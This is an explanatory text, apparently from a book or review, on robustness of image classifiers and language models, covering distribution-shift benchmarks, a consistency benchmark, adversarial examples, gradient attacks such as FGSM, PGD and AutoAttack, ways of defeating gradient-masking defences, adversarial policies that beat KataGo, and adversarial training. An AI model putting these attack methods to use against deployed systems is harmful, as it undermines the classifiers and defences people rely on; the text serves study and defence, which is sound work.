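Two tests from 2019 established this approach for image classifiers. ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, adds noise, blur, fog and other damage to ImageNet's test photographs at several strengths. ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, uses new photographs. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes it as 50,000 pictures of objects in odd poses, from varied camera angles and against diverse backgrounds, with 113 of its 313 categories also in ImageNet. Classifiers of the time did much worse on both tests than on ordinary photographs.

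A classifier that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on altered ones too, so a higher score on ObjectNet does not by itself show that a model copes better with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy on shifted data beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

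$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the accuracies of many standard models on the two test sets. For example, the best classifier beat ResNet-152 by 4.6 points on the original ImageNet test and by 5.2 on the rebuilt one. Each extra point on the original test corresponds to about 1.1 points on the rebuilt one, so the fit predicts a lead of 5.1 points. The better classifier therefore has almost no extra effective robustness.

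Large pretrained models have much higher effective robustness. When Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, they compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network with the same ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 32.6%. If ResNet-101 lies on the curve for standard models, CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet is about 40 points. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, CLIP's advantage was only about 6 points.

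These figures do not show that CLIP handles unfamiliar images better, because the 400 million captioned images it was trained on probably included many odd angles and backgrounds. ObjectNet may therefore have been less of a shift for CLIP than for a network trained only on ImageNet. Li and colleagues raise the same doubt about ImageNet-C, where recent models' scores are approaching the ceiling. The reason for the high score may not matter to a developer who only wants a model that handles odd angles, but it matters a great deal if the model will be used in conditions that are rare on the web.

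### Backgrounds and textures as accidental cues

A network can fail on a harmless variation because it relies on an accidental cue that the variation removes. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass in training photographs. Networks that had learned to use the grass failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Texture can mislead a network in the same way. Standard networks classified a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant, because texture alone had been enough to tell the training categories apart.

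More photographs of the same kind do not remove such a cue, since most cows do stand on grass. To test for it, a developer can cut cows out of their photographs and paste each one onto a beach and onto a different field. The field pictures are a control, because the pasting itself may cause errors. If accuracy falls on the beach pictures but not on the field pictures, the background is probably the cause. Some cues of this kind can be left in place. Grass is useful evidence that a distant brown shape is a cow, as long as cows also stand on grass in the pictures the model is used on.

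### The questions in Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, applies both kinds of check to language and multimodal models. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions that are easy to explain, need no expertise and make a failure look absurd. For example, models have to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

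A question qualified as a "seed" only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers then wrote variants of each seed by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. A variant had to test the same skill at the same difficulty, although its answer could differ, and at least one of seven models had to fail it. This produced 315 families of related questions.

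Four people then answered each seed without calculators or other tools. Kelly and colleagues dropped the 64 families in which fewer than three people solved the seed, and removed another 115 after an audit for ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. The final benchmark has 136 families, each with one seed and three variants. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image.

Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers against reference answers. A model from a different company then checked the answers marked wrong and found that about 3% of them might be correct or defensible.

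### How the consistency score works

The consistency score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, which is 16 right answers in a row. If the model got prompt $j$ right on $c_j$ of its six tries, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

There are $\binom{6}{4}=15$ ways to pick four tries out of six. If one try was wrong, 5 of the 15 selections leave it out, so that prompt contributes a factor of 1/3. With two wrong tries the factor is 1/15, and with three or more it is zero. A model that gets 23 of 24 answers in a family right therefore has 96% accuracy on that family but a consistency score of 33%. The benchmark averages this score over all 136 families.

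The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their consistency scores averaged 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because 16 tries give a model more chances to fail than one. If a model with 97% accuracy erred independently on each try, all 16 answers would be right $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the time. If it was instead always right or always wrong on each prompt, and the four prompts were independent, the figure would be $0.97^4$, or 89%. The table repeats both calculations for five of the models, using each one's own accuracy.

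| Model | One try | At least one of four tries at a prompt | All 16 tries in a family | All 16 if tries were independent | All 16 if only prompts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 70% | 91% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% | 59% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 49% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% | 34% | 76% |
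| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 22% |

The observed scores are close to the last column, so most errors recur on particular prompts. This limits how much developers can gain by rerunning a prompt. Even if they could always pick the right answer from four tries, accuracy would rise by 15 points for Flash-Lite but only 0.1 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, because Astra gets the same few prompts wrong nearly every time.

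Within a family, however, failing one prompt was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others. Each of the 12 best models failed just one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of the families where it had any failure. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three prompts combined. A change that looks harmless to a person can evidently make a question much harder for most models of the same generation.

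Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. That standard is very lenient, since a program guessing among four options would meet it 99% of the time ($1-0.75^{16}=0.99$). The 2% of prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra almost never solves look more like gaps in ability than lapses. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

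The consistency score also adds little to the ranking. Ordering the 18 models by their accuracy on single tries gives the same list, except that two neighbouring pairs swap places. The score is more useful for showing what a small difference in accuracy means over many tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency. (About 4 of those 29.4 points come from refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures.)

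The same weakness appears in work that needs many correct steps. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents, reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while overall reliability improved only slightly and reliability on open-ended tasks barely improved.

### Errors of perception

Errors of perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Most were misjudgements of a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounts of objects (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and partly hidden objects repeatedly caused difficulty.

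A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it on 84% of cases. The 73% is also a total over all 18 models. The two weakest produced about a third of the wrong answers and the five best only about 9%, so the figure describes the best models only loosely. Even so, all of the top nine models had lower consistency scores on families with images than on families without them.

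Longer reasoning improved consistency much less on vision tasks than on mathematical and rule-following tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. If a model has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the same mistake.

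About 8% of wrong answers came from accidental cues in language. The model gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle although a key detail was different, or it accepted a false premise. It relied on familiar wording, much as an image classifier can rely on grass in the background to recognize a cow.

### Why the scores are not error rates for ordinary use

The benchmark includes only prompts that some model failed, so its scores cannot estimate how often a model fails on everyday questions. For example, five models with four tries each make 20 attempts at a candidate question. If the models get a question wrong 1% of the time, independently on each try, it has an 18% chance of being included. At an error rate of 10%, the chance is 88%. Starting from 1,000 questions of the first kind and 50 of the second, this selection would raise the average error rate from 1.4% to 2.7%. The effect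 could be far larger if most everyday questions almost never cause an error.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished writing the questions, and that models do about equally well on seeds and variants. The first point is a good one, because they did not choose the questions for the failures of those 16 models, though new models may share weaknesses with old ones. The second point does not help, because the variants had to pass a similar filter. The choice of models for the filter may also affect the ranking. Three of the seven came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so if weaknesses pass from one model to its successor, the questions are somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models.

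People working without tools were right 90.8% of the time on the final seeds, which is below the best models' accuracy on single tries. That figure is probably too high, because Kelly and colleagues used the same human answers to decide which seeds to keep. They did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows what a person's consistency score would be.

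The benchmark shows that the best models of late 2026 still make repeatable mistakes on simple questions. To estimate the rate of such mistakes in ordinary use, a developer can randomly sample real requests, write the variants before running any model, and apply the same formula.

### What an inconsistent answer reveals about the three failures

Two different answers to an identical prompt show only that the model gives some probability to each. The cause could be any of the three failures or just a hard question. Setting the sampling temperature to 0 makes the answers nearly always agree, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, it will repeat that wrong answer. Agreement over a few runs is weak evidence of reliability, since six right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on that prompt. Most image classifiers always give the same answer for the same image,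 so only the variations are informative for them.

A model that answers a benchmark question but fails altered versions of it may have memorised the original. *Humanity's First Exam* gives little evidence of this, because its seed questions were new and were about as hard for the models as the variants. An overfitted model can still pass a test of harmless variations if its training included the same kinds of alteration.

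A variation sometimes turns a common case into a rare one. Darkening a photograph of a cyclist makes it resemble one taken at night, and the training set may contain few of those. If accuracy is also low on real night-time photographs, the variation has uncovered a weak subgroup. Measuring consistency alone would not have revealed it, because a network can give the same wrong answer every time.

Passing the test is not evidence that a network is safe from an attacker. If one in a thousand small changes to an image fools the network, ten random changes have about a 1% chance of including one that does, but an attacker can search for one. Failing the test is more informative, because if ordinary changes in brightness or wording already cause errors, an attacker who can make the same changes needs no special skill to cause them.

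## Measuring vulnerability to adversarial inputs

Researchers usually estimate a network's robust accuracy by attacking it and measuring the fraction of images it still classifies correctly. This figure means little without the threat model, which specifies what the attacker is allowed to do, because almost any network looks robust against a very limited attacker.

### What the attacker may do

For images, a threat model usually sets a distance and a limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the images that an attacker may substitute for an original $x$ as all those within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

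$$\{z\in[0,1]^d : \lVert z-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, three for each pixel, and each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). With $p=\infty$, the distance is the largest change to any single value. With $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change many values a little or a few values a lot.

On CIFAR-10, researchers usually limit the L∞ distance to 8/255 and the L2 distance to 0.5. On ImageNet, they often limit the L∞ distance to 4/255. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so 1/255 is the smallest possible step. The two CIFAR-10 limits permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and under the L2 limit an attacker could change all of them by only about 2/255 each, or change a single value by half its range. A network's robust accuracy under one limit therefore can't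 replace a test under the other.

The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and any defence around it, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) aimed their ImageNet attacks at randomly chosen categories because they considered confusing two similar breeds of dog hardly a meaningful failure. A developer who wants to show that a network is robust has to meet the harder standard of ruling out every wrong answer.

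These limits make experiments easy to compare, but real attackers don't have to stay within them. Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which bright stickers made a network read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Stickers change a few pixels by a lot, so a network could withstand every change of up to 8/255 and still misread that sign. Developers should therefore base the threat model on what someone could do to the finished product.

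### The discovery of adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found that changes too small for a person to see could make a deep network label a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers first suspected that deep networks were too irregular or had overfitted.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reviews two of the group's other findings, which count against those explanations. Networks with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassified the same altered image. If each network had merely fitted the noise in its own training set, an image made to fool one should rarely fool another. Simple linear classifiers, which are not irregular, were also vulnerable.

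### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the cause was the number of inputs. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of the input values, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker who may change each value by $\varepsilon$ should raise those with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, which moves the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight in a linear classifier is 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who changes each value by 1/255 can move the score by $150{,}528\times0.01/255$, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this can lower a confidence of 99.7% to 50%, even though each change is the smallest that an 8-bit image file can store.

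If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift in the score is then $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times0.01/255$, about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller than 5.9. Each value would typically have to change by 1.5, more than the whole range from dark to bright, for random changes to move the score by 5.9.

For a linear classifier, the worst-case change to an input can be calculated exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% when they changed each pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction. The change is large, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white.

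Deep networks also withstand random noise far better than adversarial attacks. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories and found a successful attack for about 90% of test images. For each of those images, they tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the attack. In the typical pair of categories, at least one of these changes fooled the network for only 2.6% of the images. On ImageNet, where images have many more values, an attack fooled a standard network on 94.2% of images, and random changes up to ten times as large fooled it on 2.5% of those images.

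Random noise is a poor test of adversarial vulnerability. Sutton and colleagues proved that, near a flat boundary between two classes, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of input values, so testing more random samples hardly helps.

Deep networks are not simply linear, however. Many are exactly linear only within small regions of input space, and if Goodfellow and colleagues' account were literally true, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the networks switched between linear regions more often along the direction of the attack than along random directions. These results are compatible with the idea that many small effects add up, but they contradict the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.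 The adding up of small effects also doesn't explain why training should produce weights that an attacker can exploit.

### Real but fragile patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that networks learn them because ordinary training rewards anything predictive.

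For two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, let a feature $f(x)$ be any number computed from the image. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change that the threat model allows:

$$E[\,y f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A floppy ear still looks like a dog's ear after tiny changes to its pixels. But suppose a faint texture raises certain pixels by 2/255 in pictures of dogs and lowers them by 2/255 in pictures of cats. The texture predicts the label as well as the ear does in ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can easily reverse it.

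To test whether networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as something else, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, an image of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

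| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result in the last row is the most informative. If all dog images are labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network in the experiment classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also appears in ordinary photographs.

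This also explains why one altered image can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made against the original network.

### Objections to the account

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, collected responses from other researchers, two of whom were sceptical at first but reproduced the main result. One of them, Goh (2019), tested in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether the alterations had introduced faint traces of ordinary visible features. They had when the target classes were random, since a linear model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy, well above guessing. With fixed target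 classes it reached only 6.8%, so leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

The other, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes from a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes, the network trained on the relabelled images scored 2.5% on correctly labelled ones, as one would expect if it had learned only from the visible shapes.

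Nakkiran also built a case in which overfitting causes the vulnerability. The task was to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a network was trained until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

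Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile patterns were the only cause. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each cause is. They attacked one network and checked how much the same alteration changed the combined output of four others that differed only in their random starting points. If the output hardly changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks of size 3/255 changed the combined output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255, the usual limit, only 0.2% did, so standard attacks of that size on an ordinary network nearly always exploit patterns that similar networks share.

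Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether those patterns are useful across different training methods. They built training images that contained only the fragile patterns. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training with labels reached 65% of the accuracy it gets from the original images. A method that learns without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, reached only 7% of its original accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training than to real features. In a philosophical paper, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) compares the patterns to lens flares, which can also help prediction without being part of the scene.

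Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a robust network, and found that ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with changes of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. Removing fragile patterns from a dataset is evidently much harder than showing that they exist.

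Like the accidental cues described earlier, fragile patterns still predict the label in new test data from the same source, so a model that scores well on that data can still be vulnerable to attacks.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The standard attacks reuse the calculus of training. An attack holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each input value and moves the input to increase it. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, is

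$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $\nabla_x J$ the list of its rates of change with respect to the input values. Each value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. For the linear classifier above, this is the best possible attack.

In a deep network, the best direction can change along the way, so one large step may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the direction each time. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and gives the update as

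$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. For example, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, five upward steps would take a pixel value from 100 to 110, but $\Pi$ keeps it at 108. The attack often starts from a random point within the limit, and a tester can repeat it from several such points.

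An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies the original correctly and every attack on it fails. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is 0%, but averaging the network's accuracy over the two attacks would wrongly give 50%.

### AutoAttack

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. Its fixed step size may be too large or too small, and the gradient of its usual loss, cross-entropy, vanishes when the network is very confident. Suppose the three highest scores for an image are 10, 7 and 4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the network's predictions, but it brings the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so PGD does not change the image. Croce and Hein found a published defence with this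 problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

Their solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that the tester does not need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and halve it whenever progress stalls, returning each time to the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy. The other uses a form of the loss

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

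adapted to aim at particular wrong classes. In this formula, $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 10, 7 and 4, the loss is $-3/6=-0.5$, and it is still −0.5 after multiplying them all by 100. The remaining attacks work differently. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack uses no gradients at all, but tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, up to 5,000 times.

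A weaker attack can make networks appear more robust than they are. The same 43 defended networks had an average robust accuracy of 54.84% under one of the better versions of PGD with cross-entropy, but 48.53% under the self-adjusting version with the new loss.

Croce and Hein also used AutoAttack to test over 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known robust accuracy, since an attack designed for one particular defence may lower its accuracy further.

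### Defences that only blocked the test

Athalye and colleagues showed that weak attacks can badly mislead researchers. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which supposedly withstood white-box attackers. Seven made the gradient useless to the attack without making the network robust.

Some of these defences processed the image with a step that has no useful gradient. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of ten, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD finds no adversarial example. But rounding barely changes the image, so an attacker can run the rounded image through the network and compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. This gradient is approximate, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial example.

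Other defences altered each image at random, so a gradient computed for one alteration was wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. A third kind of defence passed the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. They got around this by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables to avoid those computations.

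These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits set in the original papers. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the one partly defeated. The two other defences, which did not depend on useless gradients, were both forms of adversarial training.

The study also lists warning signs that a tester can check without knowing how a defence works.

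| Warning sign | Why it suggests a faulty test |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one | The repeated attack can search further, so it has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | The gradient should be a much better guide than chance |
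| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one did |
| An attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |

A convenient way to run the last check is to let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.5. The attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey, and the network must give them all the same answer. On a test with ten equally common categories, its true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%. If measured robust accuracy under PGD is 30% at this limit, the attack is missing adversarial inputs that exist. Passing all these checks is reassuring, but Athalye and colleagues warn that they may not catch every case.

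### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

A successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because a better attack might succeed. Accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for the images tested. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the network's answer.

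For a linear score, the two bounds are equal. In the example with 150,528 inputs, changing each value by at most 1/255 can move the score by at most 5.9. If the correct class leads by 6, the answer is safe from every such attack, even ones not yet invented, but the one-step attack will change the answer if the lead is only 5.

A deep network is usually too complicated for an exact calculation, so proofs rely on cautious estimates of how far its scores could move, and they may fail to cover an image that is in fact safe. Suppose that attacks fool a network, or the network is already wrong, on 400 of 1,000 test images, and that a proof covers 450 others. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 45% and 60%. No attack tried so far has fooled the network on the remaining 150 images, but another attack might. Sampling error adds an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way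 for a test of 1,000 images.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

Adversarial vulnerability also occurs outside image recognition, and can involve more than tiny changes to an input. In the board game Go, an attacker can make any legal move, and the best programs have long been stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs, by having the opponent play repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs.

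In its most effective strategy, the opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo responds too late to save the stones. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other Go programs that the opponent had not trained against, much as an altered image can fool several networks.

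The weakness proved hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions that contained such rings, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of the defended programs withstood the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three defences, mostly with new versions of the ring. Testing only against the old opponent would have made some of these defences look successful. Language model defences also look stronger than they are when developers test them only against a fixed set of attacks.

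## Reducing vulnerability to adversarial inputs

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. It takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and the best networks trained this way still fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

### One step of adversarial training

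Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta\ E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of alterations the threat model allows. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no permitted attack can succeed, whether or not anyone has invented it yet. But no program can find the exact maximum for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD, the attack that takes many small steps along the gradient.

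In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the limit was 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. For each batch, the training program started from a random point within the limit and took seven PGD steps of size 2. It then updated the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, using their original labels. When an image came up again, the program computed a new attack on it using the updated weights.

In the earlier example of a faint texture that distinguishes dogs from cats, the attack reverses the texture in the training images. A network that relies on the texture then has a higher loss, so training favours features the attack cannot reverse, such as ear shape.

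Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights on the attacked images alone, because for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst alteration is also the gradient of the maximum loss. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD may miss the worst alteration, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points on a handful of images, the final losses were all similar, which suggests that much worse alterations are hard to find by following gradients.

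Their best CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images. The network also had to be large, because small ones trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they were accurate after ordinary training.

### The cost, and a cheaper version that can collapse

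Each attack step needs its own pass through the network and back. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. (It is not eleven times because the attack steps skip the gradients for the weights.)

A one-step attack takes much less computation, but it produces such a narrow range of altered images that the network can learn to handle only those. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a standard CIFAR-10 network tested with AutoAttack. With a limit of 4/255, one-step training gave 61.58% robust accuracy. With 8/255, it gave 0.00% in all three runs, while clean accuracy stayed at 84.89%. A modified one-step method reached 42.43%. A developer who watched only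 clean accuracy would miss the collapse, so anyone using a one-step method should regularly test the network with a stronger attack during training.

Adversarial training also needs far more images than CIFAR-10's 50,000, partly because robustness to new images can fall late in training. Developers now generate the extra images with a diffusion model. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a vision transformer trained only on the original images classified 56.9% of images correctly under a 40-step attack. When trained with nine generated images for every original, it classified 73.8% correctly.

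Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the generator in this recipe learned from no additional real photographs. The generated images therefore probably help more by keeping the network from repeatedly fitting the same 50,000 pictures than by providing new information about cats or lorries. Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to match the diffusion model's internal features, which further improved both clean and robust accuracy.

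### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of 186 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives the most robust model on each of its benchmarks, next to the best results of Wu and colleagues. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Benchmark and limit | Most robust model on RobustBench | Wu and colleagues |
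|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 95.76% / 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 97.00% / 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 82.45% / 44.07% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% / 62.12% | not tested |

The leaderboard's models have slightly higher robust accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 the transformer's clean accuracy is seven points higher and its robust accuracy 0.7 points lower, a trade that many developers would accept. The perturbation limit for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet figure doesn't show that ImageNet is easier. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress on this test has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting to it.

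Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reported higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They built a network from simulated oscillators that synchronise with their neighbours, and pretrained it to predict one altered view of an image from another. Without adversarial training, its accuracy was 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers and 86.81% on clean images.

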